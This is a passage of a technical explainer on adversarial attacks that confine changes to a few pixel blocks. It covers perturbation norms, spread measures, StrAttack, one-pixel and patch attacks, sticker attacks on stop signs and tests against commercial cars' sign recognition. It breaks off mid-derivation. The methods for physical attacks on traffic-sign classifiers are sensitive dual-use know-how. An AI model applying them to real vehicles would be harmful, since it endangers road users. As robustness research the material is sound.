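# Group-sparse adversarial attacks on image classifiers: perturbations confined to a few blocks

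## What is an adversarial perturbation, and how is its spread measured?

An adversarial perturbation is an array of changes that an attacker adds to an image's pixel values so that an image classifier, a program that assigns each image one label from a fixed list, gets the label wrong. A person can usually still see what the original image showed. A group-sparse adversarial attack looks for a perturbation that changes only a few blocks, where a block is a set of neighbouring pixels, with all their colour channels, treated as one unit. These attacks are of interest partly because the changed blocks may show where a classifier is vulnerable. Such perturbations also have physical counterparts, and *Sparse-PGD* (Zhong and Liu, 2024) gives stickers on road signs as an example.

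*Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013) introduced the term "adversarial examples" for the altered images. These images fool a classifier far more because of the pattern of the changes than because of their size. In the paper's tests on MNIST, a collection of small grey-scale images of handwritten digits, adversarial perturbations with a standard deviation of about 0.06 (for pixel values from 0 to 1) reduced the accuracy of both a linear classifier and a small neural network to 0%. Random noise with a standard deviation of 1 made the digits hardly readable, yet 51% of them were still classified correctly.

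### The classifier and the attack problem

A colour image is an array $x$ with a height, a width and usually three channels, for red, green and blue. Image files store each entry, called a channel value, as an integer from 0 to 255, and most software rescales it to between 0 and 1. An image from CIFAR-10, a standard test set of small colour photographs in ten classes, has 32×32 = 1,024 pixels and therefore 3,072 channel values.

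The classifier uses this array to compute a score for each class $i$, called the logit $Z(x)_i$. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities that sum to 1, and the class with the highest probability becomes the label. A loss $\mathcal{L}(x, y)$ measures how poorly the scores fit a given label $y$. The usual choice is cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that the classifier gives to $y$. Training adjusts the model's parameters to lower the loss, while an attack keeps the parameters fixed and adjusts the image. The attack uses the gradient of the loss with respect to the image, an array of the same shape as $x$ whose entries give the rate at which the loss changes as each channel value increases.

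Write $\delta$ for the perturbation and $t$ for the label the attacker wants. The basic attack problem is then

$$\min_{\delta}\ \mathcal{L}(x+\delta,\,t) + \lambda\, D(\delta) \quad \text{subject to every entry of } x+\delta \text{ lying in } [0,1].$$

The loss term moves the image towards the wrong label, the distortion $D$ penalises the perturbation, and $\lambda > 0$ sets their relative weight. Attacks differ mainly in their choice of $D$. If $D$ is the Euclidean length, the attack tends to change every pixel slightly, while a penalty on the number of changed blocks makes the perturbation group-sparse.

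Szegedy and colleagues already used this form, with a loss plus a weighted length. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, kept it but moved the weight, now called $c$, to the misclassification term, and then tried seven different versions of that term. The quality of the results differed by a factor of three. The version they found most effective works on the logits directly:

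$$\max\Big(\max_{i\neq t} Z(x+\delta)_i - Z(x+\delta)_t,\ 0\Big).$$

This term falls to zero once no other class scores higher than $t$, and after that the optimiser can lower the objective only by shrinking the perturbation. On MNIST the attack rarely succeeded when the weight $c$ was below 0.1. When $c$ was above 1 it always succeeded, but with larger perturbations than necessary. Carlini and Wagner therefore search for the smallest $c$ for which the attack still succeeds.

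To keep pixel values in range, the attacker can clip the image back into $[0,1]$ after each gradient step, or can write each new pixel value as $\tfrac{1}{2}(\tanh(u)+1)$, which always stays in range, and optimise over $u$. A real image also needs integer values, so the attacker rounds at the end. Rounding matters for sparse attacks because an optimiser often leaves many entries of $\delta$ close to zero but not exactly zero, and rounding removes any change smaller than half of one of the 255 steps between pixel values. Heshmati, Soleimani Roudi and colleagues (2025), in *A Versatile Framework for Designing Group-Sparse Adversarial Attacks*, describe the rounding step as crucial to their method for this reason.

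Many attacks use a budget instead of a penalty. They maximise the loss on the true label over all perturbations whose size stays below some limit $\varepsilon$. Each iteration takes a step along the gradient (or its signs) and then projects the result back into the permitted set. Because the size limit is fixed, these attacks can be compared by their success rates. With a penalty, the attacker can keep adjusting the weight until the label flips, as Heshmati and colleagues do when they raise the weight on misclassification and restart after a failure. Success rates of 100% are common in that setting, so attacks have to be compared by how large and how widely spread their perturbations are.

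### What the attacker knows and wants

In a white-box attack, the attacker knows the model's architecture and parameters and can compute gradients. In a black-box attack, the attacker can only query the model and observe its outputs. Zhong and Liu note that black-box methods for sparse perturbations usually need thousands of queries per image. Nearly all attacks in the group-sparse literature are white-box.

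An untargeted attack succeeds if the classifier outputs any wrong label. In the formula above, the attacker can replace the loss on $t$ with the negative of the loss on the true label, or can target whichever wrong label currently has the highest probability. A targeted attack must produce one chosen label, and its difficulty depends heavily on which label is chosen. Carlini and Wagner ran their attack against every wrong label. For MNIST digits, the mean Euclidean length of the perturbation was 1.94 for the easiest label, 3.47 for a random label and 6.03 for the hardest label (the worst-case attack).

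Papers differ in how they find the worst case when there are many classes. On ImageNet, a standard large collection of photographs with 1,000 classes, Carlini and Wagner sampled 100 wrong labels. Sadiku, Wagner and Pokutta (2023), in *GSE*, drew ten per image and took the hardest, while Heshmati and colleagues target the label to which the classifier gives the least confidence. The hardest of ten random labels tends to be easier than the hardest of 999, so worst-case figures from different papers are only loosely comparable.

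The attack success rate is the share of attacked images that fool the classifier as intended: if $m$ of $n$ attempts succeed, it is $m/n$. The classifier mislabels some images before any attack, and an untargeted attack on those succeeds with no perturbation, so Heshmati and colleagues attack only images that the classifier labels correctly. The averages printed beside the success rate normally cover only successful attempts, so a weak attack can have a low average perturbation length. When Carlini and Wagner computed the misclassification term from the softmax probabilities instead of the logits, the mean length for worst-case targets was 2.93, compared with 6.03 for the logits. But the softmax version succeeded on only 18% of the images, compared with 100% for the logits, so its average covers only the easier images.

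### Norms: how large is the perturbation?

Four quantities, all loosely called norms, serve as measures of size:

- $\ell_0$, the number of non-zero entries of $\delta$;
- $\ell_1$, the sum of their absolute values;
- $\ell_2$, the Euclidean length, or the square root of the sum of squares;
- $\ell_\infty$, the largest absolute value.

Different measures of a perturbation can disagree sharply. In *Structured Adversarial Attack*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2018) compared their group-sparse attack, StrAttack, with Carlini and Wagner's $\ell_2$ attack on CIFAR-10, using random target labels. The mean Euclidean lengths were almost identical, at 0.353 for StrAttack and 0.347 for Carlini and Wagner's attack. Yet StrAttack changed an average of 487 channel values, while Carlini and Wagner's attack changed 2,956, nearly the whole image. StrAttack's largest single change was bigger, at 0.050 against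 0.036.

The $\ell_0$ count is ambiguous for colour images because each pixel has three channels, so it can count either changed pixels or changed channel values. Carlini and Wagner count a pixel once if any of its channels differs, as do Zhong and Liu. Xu and colleagues write of pixels, but their ImageNet counts for dense attacks reach about 268,000, and a 299×299 image has only 89,401 pixels, so those figures must be channel values. The choice of count can change which attack ranks as sparser. Heshmati and colleagues built one version of their attack to minimise changed values and another to minimise changed pixels, and ran both untargeted on ResNet152, a large image classifier. The value-wise version changed 141 values across 131 pixels, while the pixel-wise version changed 256 values across 98 pixels. The pixel count is more sensible because an observer sees a pixel change whichever channel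 was altered. From here on, "changed pixels" counts each pixel once, however many of its channels differ.

A stricter objection applies to both counts. Duhme, Eilers and Jiang (2026), in *Exploring Sparsity and Smoothness of Arbitrary Lp Norms in Adversarial Attacks*, argue that tiny changes are invisible anyway, so a measure should register how unequally the perturbation distributes its strength. One of the two measures they adopt, the Hoyer measure, rescales the ratio of $\ell_1$ to $\ell_2$ so that it equals 0 when all $N$ entries have the same magnitude and 1 when a single entry is non-zero:

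$$\frac{\sqrt{N} - \ell_1/\ell_2}{\sqrt{N}-1}.$$

The Hoyer measure deals with near-zero entries, but neither it nor the norms measure location, because shuffling the entries of $\delta$ leaves them all unchanged. For example, if four pixels of a 6×6 grey-scale image change by 0.5 each, then $\ell_0 = 4$, $\ell_1 = 2$, $\ell_2 = 1$, $\ell_\infty = 0.5$ and the Hoyer measure is 0.8, whether the four pixels form a square or sit far apart.

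### Spread: where do the changes lie?

Spread depends on where the changed pixels lie relative to one another. Researchers measure their position relative to the pictured object separately, using the interpretability score, which is the share of the perturbation's Euclidean norm that falls on pixels a saliency map marks as important. Measuring spread starts with a mask that has a 1 for each changed pixel and a 0 elsewhere. The sum of the mask is the number of changed pixels, which sets the scale but doesn't show how the pixels are arranged.

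To count clusters, Sadiku and colleagues treat the mask as a graph, link adjacent 1s and count the separate connected regions. Anyone recomputing the count has to decide whether pixels that touch only at a corner are adjacent, because this determines whether a diagonal line of changed pixels is one cluster or many. A bigger weakness is that the count does not depend on the size of each region, so a perturbation that covers the entire image is a single cluster. In Sadiku and colleagues' untargeted tests on an ImageNet classifier, an earlier attack called FWnucl scored better on this measure than their own attack, GSE, averaging 3.79 clusters to GSE's 8.42, even though it changed 13,760 pixels per image and GSE changed 1,629.

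The block count responds to both extent and arrangement. It is the number of blocks that hold at least one changed pixel, and its value depends on which blocks are on the list. Xu and colleagues generate the list by sliding a square mask of side $r$ across the image in steps of $S$ pixels, which on a $W \times H$ image yields

$$\left(\frac{W-r}{S}+1\right)\left(\frac{H-r}{S}+1\right)$$

blocks. With $S = r$ the blocks tile the image as a fixed grid, and each pixel belongs to exactly one. With $S = 1$ the list contains every overlapping window of that size. Counts over groups listed in advance remain in current use: *Robustness Verification against Patch Attacks via Group-Lasso Semidefinite Relaxation* (2026) models the attacker with a vector of zeros and ones that marks the attacked groups, at most $k$ of them. Sadiku and colleagues object that a count on a partition relies heavily on how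 one happens to cut up the image, and they count over all overlapping windows instead.

Three arrangements of four changed pixels in the 6×6 image illustrate their objection. With 2×2 blocks, the image has 9 fixed grid blocks and 25 overlapping windows. The first arrangement is a square filling rows 3–4 and columns 3–4, which is exactly one grid block. The second is the same square moved diagonally by one pixel, to rows 4–5 and columns 4–5. The third has one pixel in each quadrant, where rows 2 and 5 cross columns 2 and 5.

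| Arrangement | Changed pixels | Clusters | Grid blocks touched (of 9) | Overlapping windows touched (of 25) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Square, aligned with the grid | 4 | 1 | 1 | 9 |
| Square, shifted by one pixel | 4 | 1 | 4 | 9 |
| One pixel per quadrant | 4 | 4 | 4 | 16 |

The shift leaves the perturbation just as concentrated but raises its grid count from 1 to 4. Four scattered pixels also have a grid count of 4, so this count cannot distinguish them from a misaligned cluster. The window count is 9 for the square in both positions, because a window touches the square whenever the window's top-left corner falls in one of three rows and one of three columns. The scattered pixels have a window count of 16, because each lies in four windows that contain none of the others.

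The gap widens with larger windows. Heshmati and colleagues evaluate all attacks with 8×8 windows moved one pixel at a time. Away from the image's edges, a 2×2 square then touches 9×9 = 81 windows, while four pixels far apart touch 4×64 = 256. Window counts are therefore much larger than the number of separate places an attack has touched, and two papers' counts are comparable only if both use the same window size and image size.

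The window count also has faults, mostly near the border. A corner pixel of the 6×6 image belongs to only one window, so four changed pixels in the four corners score 4, better than the compact square in the middle. On a 32×32 image with 8×8 windows, about two thirds of the pixels are close enough to an edge to belong to fewer than 64 windows. On a 224×224 image, a common input size for ImageNet classifiers, the share is about an eighth. On small images, the count can also get close to its maximum. A CIFAR-10 image contains 625 windows of 8×8 pixels, and in Heshmati and colleagues' worst-case tests StrAttack touched 602 of them on average while changing 301 of the 1,024 pixels.

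## How do attacks confined to blocks differ from dense, pixel-sparse and patch attacks?

Every attack limits the perturbation, because an unlimited one could turn a photograph of a dog into one of a truck, and the classifier would be right to change its label. A dense attack limits the perturbation's overall strength, a pixel-sparse attack the number of changed pixels, a group-sparse attack the number of changed blocks, and a patch attack the changed area. The optimiser makes heavy use of whatever the limit does not restrict, which largely determines what the perturbation looks like to a person.

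### Four ways to limit a perturbation

Carlini and Wagner's $\ell_2$ attack, the standard example of a dense attack, penalises the Euclidean length of the perturbation. Because this length depends on squares, one change of 0.1 gives the same length as a hundred changes of 0.01, although the hundred changes total ten times as much. The attack therefore spreads tiny changes over nearly every pixel. A person comparing the original and altered images would normally see no difference.

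*One Pixel Attack for Fooling Deep Neural Networks* (Su, Vargas and Sakurai, 2017) changes a single pixel, by any amount. Each candidate change consists of five numbers, two for the pixel's position and three for its new colour. The search uses differential evolution, which starts with 400 random candidates and combines them into 400 new ones. It then compares each new candidate with an old one and keeps the better of the two, repeating this for up to 100 rounds. The attack needs only the classifier's output probabilities, so it works as a black-box attack.

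Changing one pixel is often not enough to fool a classifier. The untargeted attack succeeded on 23% to 35% of the CIFAR-10 images that the classifier had labelled correctly, depending on the network. It fooled AlexNet, an older classifier, on 16% of ImageNet photographs. Su and colleagues also report large changes to the attacked pixel, averaging 123 to 158 steps out of 255 in each colour channel. Such a pixel can stand out as an off-colour speck on a 32×32 image but is easy to overlook among the 51,529 pixels of a 227×227 photograph.

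StrAttack, the group-sparse attack by Xu and colleagues, is a compromise between dense and pixel-sparse attacks. They argue that a perturbation can become visible by changing too many pixels or by changing a few pixels too much. Their objective keeps Carlini and Wagner's penalty on the perturbation's length, adds a penalty that pushes whole blocks to zero, and caps the largest single change. The optimiser chooses both the blocks and the pattern inside them. On CIFAR-10, StrAttack's largest change averaged about 13 steps out of 255, roughly a tenth of the one-pixel attack's.

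A patch attack gives up on invisibility. The attacker chooses an area and replaces everything in it, where the other three attacks add small or large changes to what is already there. With a mask $m$ that is 1 inside the area and 0 elsewhere, and patch content $p$, the altered image is

$$x' = (1-m)\odot x + m\odot p,$$

where $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry. The content of $p$ can be any colours at all, and a person sees an obviously foreign square or sticker.

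Karmon, Zoran and Goldberg (2018), in *LaVAN*, tested how small such an area can be. They used a 42×42 square near the corner of a 299×299 image, covering about 2% of its pixels and none of the main object. For each of 14 target labels, they trained one patch to work across many images, then pasted it into 100 new ones. With ordinary colour values, the patches made Inception v3, a widely used ImageNet classifier, output the target label in 74.1% of attempts and some wrong label in 78.9%. The paper's higher figures, including 100% for any wrong label, come from patches with values outside the range an image can hold.

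| Kind of attack | What the attacker limits | What stays free | What a person would see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dense (Carlini–Wagner $\ell_2$) | Overall strength | Number and position of changed pixels | Usually nothing |
| Pixel-sparse (one-pixel) | Number of changed pixels | Position and strength | One or a few off-colour specks |
| Group-sparse (StrAttack) | Number of changed blocks, and strength | Choice of blocks and the pattern inside them | Usually little, at most faint texture in some regions |
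| Patch (Adversarial Patch, LaVAN) | Area | All content inside the area | An obvious foreign object |

The entries in the last column follow from the size of the changes. None of these comparisons asked human viewers what they noticed.

Papers do not always distinguish these kinds of attack. *Localizing Adversarial Attacks To Produces More Imperceptible Noise* (2025) describes localised attacks as often less perceptible and lists LaVAN among them, though LaVAN's noise is visible by design. The 2025 paper's own method adapts standard dense attacks to add noise only inside a mask, $x + N\odot M$. It differs from a patch because the original image remains underneath, and from StrAttack because StrAttack's optimiser selects the blocks.

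### StrAttack against the Carlini–Wagner attack

Xu and colleagues presented StrAttack as the first attempt to build group sparsity into an adversarial attack, and they compared it with Carlini and Wagner's $\ell_2$ attack. They ran each attack 900 times against Inception v3 on ImageNet, using 100 random images with nine random target labels each. StrAttack divided each 299×299 image into a fixed grid of 529 blocks of 13×13 pixels. Both attacks succeeded in all 900 attempts.

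| Target label | Attack | Changed channel values | Sum of changes ($\ell_1$) | Euclidean length ($\ell_2$) | Largest change ($\ell_\infty$) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easiest | Carlini–Wagner | 267,916 | 127 | 0.471 | 0.016 |
| Easiest | StrAttack | 14,462 | 55 | 0.719 | 0.058 |
| Random | Carlini–Wagner | 263,140 | 198 | 0.679 | 0.030 |
| Random | StrAttack | 52,328 | 152 | 1.06 | 0.075 |
| Hardest | Carlini–Wagner | 265,212 | 268 | 0.852 | 0.041 |
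| Hardest | StrAttack | 80,722 | 197 | 1.35 | 0.122 |

For random target labels, StrAttack changed 20% of the values in the image, while the dense attack changed 98%. However, StrAttack's perturbations had a 56% greater Euclidean length, and their largest change was about 19 steps out of 255, up from about 8. The trade-off was milder on small images. On CIFAR-10 the lengths were almost equal, though StrAttack's largest change was still bigger, and on MNIST the length rose by 14%. The dense attack in these comparisons is also a very good one. An older dense method, which takes ten gradient steps, had an average length of 2.2 and a largest change of 0.079 on the same task, so StrAttack's perturbations were sparser than that method's and no larger by either measure.

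StrAttack's perturbations cover more than a few blocks. It changes 52,328 channel values on average, and each 13×13 block holds 507, so the changes occupy at least 103 blocks on average, a fifth of the grid. For the hardest labels, they occupy at least 159 blocks. On the same classifier and image size, LaVAN's square patch contains 5,292 channel values, a tenth of StrAttack's average. The patch can be so much smaller because its colours are unrestricted.

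The counts in the table include changes too small for an image file to hold. Image files store values in steps of 1/255, so the Carlini–Wagner attack's 263,140 changes would have to sum to at least 1,032, but their reported sum is 198. StrAttack's 52,328 changes would have to sum to at least 205, but their reported sum is 152. Rounding would therefore lower both counts. At most about 101,000 of the Carlini–Wagner changes could survive, because each would have to be at least half a step. The five-to-one ratio between the two counts may therefore not hold for saved images.

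### Do the faint changes matter?

Xu and colleagues also made the dense Carlini–Wagner perturbations sparse by removing the weakest changes until as many values remained as in StrAttack's perturbations. Only 6.7% of the truncated perturbations still fooled the classifier, so the faint, widely spread changes were essential to the attack.

A linear model shows how this can happen. Suppose the target label's score has to rise by $m$ relative to its strongest rival, and let $g$ be the gradient of that difference with respect to the image. The shortest perturbation that achieves the rise is

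$$\delta = \frac{m\,g}{\lVert g\rVert_2^2}.$$

If we keep only the perturbation's entries in some set $S$, the rise shrinks to $m\,\lVert g_S\rVert_2^2/\lVert g\rVert_2^2$, where $g_S$ is the gradient on those entries. This is less than $m$ unless the discarded entries were all zero. The attack then fails, however small those entries were, because the original perturbation was only just large enough to succeed. Real classifiers are not linear, but Carlini and Wagner's attack also shrinks its perturbation until the label only just flips, so discarding thousands of small entries can easily undo the flip.

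The same model shows why the test does not establish that the faint changes in a dense attack are necessary. An attacker restricted to $S$ from the start would use $\delta = m\,g_S/\lVert g_S\rVert_2^2$, which succeeds. If $S$ accounts for half of $\lVert g\rVert_2^2$, this perturbation is $\sqrt{2}$ times as long as the dense one, or about 41% longer. The remaining pixels can compensate for the missing ones if the attacker optimises again after the cut.

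Xu and colleagues did not optimise the truncated perturbations again, although they do this in their own attack. StrAttack's refinement step sets the weakest values to zero and then optimises the others again. Carlini and Wagner's pixel-sparse attack similarly runs their $\ell_2$ attack, freezes a pixel that contributed little, and repeats the process on the remaining pixels. Against Inception v3, it reached random target labels in every attempt while changing an average of 410 pixels. The 6.7% figure therefore measures how fragile a finished dense perturbation is when part of it is removed, and does not measure how often dense attacks succeed under a sparsity limit.

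### From blocks to physical objects

Confining the perturbation matters more when the attacker alters a physical object instead of an image file. Someone who wants a classifier to mislabel a road sign can change the sign but not the background. This rules out an ordinary dense attack, which relies on changing every pixel. *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification* (Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues, 2017) describes this problem and several others: the camera's distance and angle keep changing, the camera may not register faint changes, and printers reproduce colours imperfectly.

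A group-sparse perturbation leaves much of the image alone, but nothing in StrAttack's objective keeps the chosen blocks on the object, so some may lie in the background. Its changes are also added digitally to the pixel values of one photograph, whereas an opaque sticker replaces the colours of the surface it covers. A change of at most 19 steps out of 255 could be lost to printing errors, camera noise or a change of light.

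Alignment is another obstacle, because a digital block stays at fixed pixel coordinates while a sign moves and grows in the frame as a car approaches. When Karmon and colleagues optimised a square of strong, visible noise for a single image and location, moving it by one pixel restored the original label with high confidence. StrAttack also optimises each perturbation for one image and does not require it to keep working after movement.

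To turn a concentrated perturbation into a sticker, an attacker therefore has to confine it to the object, make it strong enough to photograph, and optimise it over many views. Eykholt and colleagues did this in two stages. They first computed a perturbation over the whole surface of the sign with an $\ell_1$ penalty, which concentrates the changes where the classifier is most vulnerable. They used the result to decide where stickers should go, and then computed new content for those areas. With a mask $M$ for the stickers, the second problem is

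$$\min_{\delta}\ \lambda\,\lVert M\odot\delta\rVert_p + \mathrm{NPS}(\delta) + \mathbb{E}_{x_i}\Big[\mathcal{L}\big(x_i + T_i(M\odot\delta),\,t\big)\Big].$$

The term $\mathrm{NPS}$ penalises colours that a printer cannot reproduce. The expectation averages over photographs $x_i$ of the sign under different conditions, including artificially altered photographs. $T_i$ moves the stickers to match the sign's position in each photograph. The sparse digital perturbation guides the placement of the stickers, but the stickers themselves are new and much more visible.

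### Tests with printed stickers and patches

Eykholt and colleagues tested their method on a real stop sign, using black and white stickers meant to pass for graffiti or street art. They aimed to make a small network, which they had trained on 17 kinds of American road sign, classify it as a 45 mph speed limit sign. They photographed the sign at 15 combinations of distance and angle, from 5 to 40 feet away. The best sticker design produced the target label in all 15 photographs, and a design that spelled out words did so in two thirds. They then drove towards the sign at up to 20 mph, filming with a phone, and classified every tenth frame. The best design fooled the classifier in 84.8% of these frames.

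The attack worked about as well on a second classifier, trained mostly on German signs, succeeding on 80% of the stationary photographs and 87.5% of the frames from the car. The attackers had full access to both models. They also cropped the sign out of every image by hand, so the classifier never had to find it. With partly random crops instead, targeted success averaged 70% on the American classifier and 60% on the German one, though the classifiers still gave some wrong label in 90% and 100% of cases, respectively.

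The cropping prompted an early objection, because a car needs a detector, a program that finds signs within a whole scene as well as labelling them. *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs* (2017) used data shared by Eykholt's team to argue that the adversarial signs did not fool standard detectors. Eykholt and colleagues then reported that an improved version of their method could fool detectors without cropping.

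Brown, Mané and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Patch*, removed the dependence on a particular object. Their patch is meant to work in any scene. During training they pasted it into many images at random places, sizes and rotations, and maximised the average log-probability of the target label:

$$\max_{p}\ \mathbb{E}_{x,\,l,\,s}\Big[\log \Pr\big(t \mid A(p,x,l,s)\big)\Big],$$

where $A$ pastes patch $p$ into image $x$ at location $l$ after applying a transformation $s$. They trained one patch against five ImageNet classifiers at once and printed it on an ordinary colour printer. VGG16, one of the five, labelled a photograph of a table with a banana on it as a banana with 97% confidence. With the printed patch beside the banana, it labelled the scene a toaster with 99% confidence.

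The banana photograph is only a demonstration. To measure success rates, Brown and colleagues digitally pasted patches into 400 random images at each of several sizes. According to Karmon and colleagues, the patch had to cover about 10% of the image to succeed in about 90% of cases when the attacker knew the model, and about 35% when the patch was disguised. A picture of a real toaster did much worse than the optimised patch, so the patch's effect does not come merely from showing the classifier a toaster. The printed patch also had some effect on a third-party phone app, whose model the attackers had not used to train the patch, but only when it filled a large part of the picture.

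Brown and colleagues attribute the effect to salience, because the classifier must give one label to a scene with several objects and the patch is more salient than any real object. Karmon and colleagues doubt this. They took images with a patch and followed the gradient over the whole image until the original label returned. Much of the necessary change lay outside the patch, and in some images the patch itself changed little. This test locates where small changes would undo the error, which may not be where the error arises, so it weakens the salience explanation but doesn't replace it.

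### Commercial traffic-sign recognition

*Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) reported that printed signs, made without access to the target model, consistently fooled one commercial car system in real driving conditions. In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (2024), Wang, Xie and colleagues tested whether such results hold across cars. They rebuilt three published attacks that use stickers to hide a sign from a detector, including the one by Eykholt's team. They optimised the stickers on two public detectors as surrogate models, then drove four recent car models past the altered signs.

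Two of the cars recognise stop signs and three recognise speed limits, so there were 30 combinations of attack, surrogate, car and sign. Wang and colleagues ran each combination three times, at 5 mph. In 28 combinations the car recognised the sign every time. In the other two, both involving the stop-sign function of the same car, the attack worked in all three runs. The overall success rate was 6.67%, whereas the original papers had reported an average of 51.6% for transfer to other models. Stickers can therefore defeat a commercial system reliably, but success on one car is weak evidence that an attack will work on another.

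Part of the gap may come from how the cars use their detections. Wang and colleagues showed each car a sign for one to three seconds, hid it for up to a minute, and then drove past the spot. Three of the four cars still retained the detection. A hiding attack on such a car fails if the car detects the sign even briefly as it approaches. If an attack works with probability 0.9 at each of five independent moments, it hides the sign throughout with probability $0.9^5 \approx 0.59$.

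Success is usually averaged over all frames, which hides this weakness. With full access to the model, Eykholt's attack hid the stop sign in every frame at 25 to 30 metres but in only 10% of frames at 5 to 10 metres. Its average success rate was 56.8%. When Wang and colleagues modelled the car's memory, they estimated a 6.6% chance of hiding the sign for the whole approach. Memory helps attacks that make a non-existent sign appear, since one false detection is enough.

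Memory cannot explain all the failed attacks on the road, though. The one car without it resisted all six attacks on its stop-sign function, and the car that the stickers fooled does remember signs. Some attacks probably also failed because the surrogate models differ from the cars' own software, but the makers keep that software secret, and the tests could not separate the two causes.

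## How is a limit on the number of blocks written as an optimisation problem?

A group-sparse attack has to settle which blocks to change and what to add to the pixels inside them. Let $\delta_g$ stand for the entries of the perturbation in block $g$, and $\lVert\delta_g\rVert$ for their Euclidean length, or the block's norm. Zhu, Chen and Wang (2021), in *Sparse and Imperceptible Adversarial Attack via a Homotopy Algorithm*, put the block count directly into the attack problem:

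$$\min_{\delta}\ \mathcal{L}(x+\delta,t)+\lambda\,\big|\{g:\lVert\delta_g\rVert\neq 0\}\big| \quad\text{subject to}\quad \lVert\delta\rVert_\infty\le\varepsilon,\ \ 0\le x+\delta\le 1.$$

Here $\lambda$ is the penalty for each changed block, so changing one more block lowers the objective only if it lowers the loss by more than $\lambda$. The limit $\varepsilon$ keeps each change faint. Alternatively, the attacker can drop the penalty and minimise the loss over all perturbations that change at most $k$ blocks.

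Both versions are hard to solve. An attacker looking for the best ten of the 529 blocks in StrAttack's ImageNet grid has about $4\times10^{20}$ choices, and comparing any two means optimising the pixel values for each. Ranking the blocks one at a time is not enough, because the effect of changing one block depends on the changes in the others. *Optimization with Sparsity-Inducing Penalties* (Bach, Jenatton and colleagues, 2011) states that penalising the number of non-zero entries leads to hard combinatorial problems even for linear models.

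Gradients don't help choose which blocks to change either. A block adds 1 to the count whether its norm is 0.9 or 0.0001, and adds 0 only when every entry is exactly zero. The count therefore has zero gradient with respect to any block that contains a change, and no gradient where a block is zero, because the count jumps there. Plain gradient descent on the exact problem would lower the loss without limiting the number of changed blocks.

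### Substitutes for the count

The best-known substitute is the group lasso penalty, the sum of the block norms. In StrAttack, Xu and colleagues combine it with the squared length and minimise

$$\mathcal{L}(x+\delta,t)+\gamma\lVert\delta\rVert_2^2+\tau\sum_g\lVert\delta_g\rVert .$$

A perturbation of length 1 incurs a group lasso penalty of 1 if it lies in a single block. If it is spread evenly over four blocks, each has norm 0.5 and the penalty is 2. The squared length is 1 in both cases, so penalising it alone would not favour concentrating the perturbation in fewer blocks. Inside a block, the group lasso penalty depends only on the Euclidean length, which does not favour changing few pixels, as Bach and colleagues note. The group lasso is convex, so it adds no local minima of its own, although the classifier's loss has many. However, the penalty grows with a block's norm, so it also shrinks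 the perturbation in the blocks that matter most to the attack.

Kazemi, Kerdreux and Wang (2020), in *Trace-Norm Adversarial Examples*, replace each block's norm with its nuclear norm. They treat the block as a matrix and add up its singular values $s_j$, which gives the group nuclear norm:

$$\sum_g\sum_j s_j(\delta_g).$$

Singular values are the strengths of the simplest patterns that make up a matrix, each a column profile multiplied by a row profile. A 2×2 block filled with 0.5 has norm 1 and a single non-zero singular value, so its penalty is 1. A block with 0.71 in its two diagonal cells and zeros elsewhere also has norm 1, but its two singular values of 0.71 give a penalty of 1.41. Penalising the group nuclear norm thus favours few blocks and a simple pattern within each.

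Kazemi and colleagues suggest that a viewer could mistake the resulting changes, which look like local blurring, for an ordinary flaw in the picture. They also allow a different weight for each block, so that the attack can make larger changes in textured regions, where people are less likely to notice them. The penalty does not directly limit the number of changed pixels, so a simple pattern can cover every pixel of a block. This may help explain why FWnucl, the attack built on this norm, changed over eight times as many pixels as GSE in the ImageNet test described earlier.

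GSE, the attack by Sadiku and colleagues, uses a penalty on individual channel values:

$$\sum_i|\delta_i|^{1/2}.$$

A single change of 0.64 adds 0.8 to the square-root penalty, while sixteen changes of 0.04, with the same sum, add 3.2. The square root rises steeply near zero and then flattens, so small changes add a lot for their size and enlarging a big one adds little. Sadiku and colleagues warn that the penalty alone tends to produce large, easily visible changes. The penalty also does not depend on location, so it is the same for four scattered changes as for four adjacent ones of the same sizes. The grouping in GSE comes from a separate rule that lowers $\lambda$ near pixels the attack has already changed.

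Heshmati and colleagues approximate the count itself with a smooth function:

$$\sum_g\left(1-\exp\left(-\frac{\lVert\delta_g\rVert^2}{2\sigma^2}\right)\right).$$

A block whose norm equals $\sigma$ contributes 0.39 to this sum, and one with norm $3\sigma$ contributes 0.99. The penalty shrinks blocks most strongly when their norm is $\sigma$ and has almost no effect on blocks with much larger norms. If $\sigma$ is too small at the start, most blocks have norms far above it, and the gradient is as uninformative as that of the exact count. If $\sigma$ is very large, the sum is close to $\lVert\delta\rVert_2^2/2\sigma^2$, the penalty used in a dense attack.

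Heshmati and colleagues therefore start with a large $\sigma$ and reduce it in stages. For disjoint blocks of $n$ values, each changing by at most $M$, they prove that the sum is convex when $\sigma\ge M\sqrt{n}$. A 4×4 colour block has 48 values, so with changes of up to 1 the condition is $\sigma\ge 6.9$. The sum stops being convex as $\sigma$ falls. The pull towards zero also weakens as a block approaches zero, so this method depends on rounding at the end.

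The last substitute keeps the exact count but moves it to a separate variable. The attacker writes $\delta=p\odot m$, where $p$ holds the magnitudes and $m$ is a mask with 1 in the selected blocks and 0 elsewhere. A penalty or cap on $m$ then limits the number of blocks without limiting the magnitudes in $p$. *Transferable Sparse Adversarial Attack* (2021) gives a reason for the split. If an attacker solves a relaxed problem and then converts the result to 0s and 1s, the conversion loses information and the attack will probably fail.

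The mask reintroduces the problem of the missing gradient, because its entries can only be 0 or 1. Zhong and Liu give each block a continuous score and switch on the $k$ blocks with the highest scores. Small changes in the scores usually leave the ranking unchanged, so the mask tends to get stuck on a poor choice. In their formulation, only the valid pixel range limits $p$, so the changes to the selected blocks can be plainly visible.

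### Soft and hard thresholding

The group lasso and the exact count both lead to simple update rules. Near the current perturbation, the attacker replaces the loss with its linear approximation and adds a term $\tfrac{L}{2}\lVert\cdot\rVert^2$ that keeps the step short. Completing the square leaves the problem

$$\min_{y}\ \tfrac12\lVert y-c\rVert^2+t\,\Omega(y),\qquad c=\delta-\tfrac1L\nabla\mathcal{L},\quad t=\tfrac{\lambda}{L},$$

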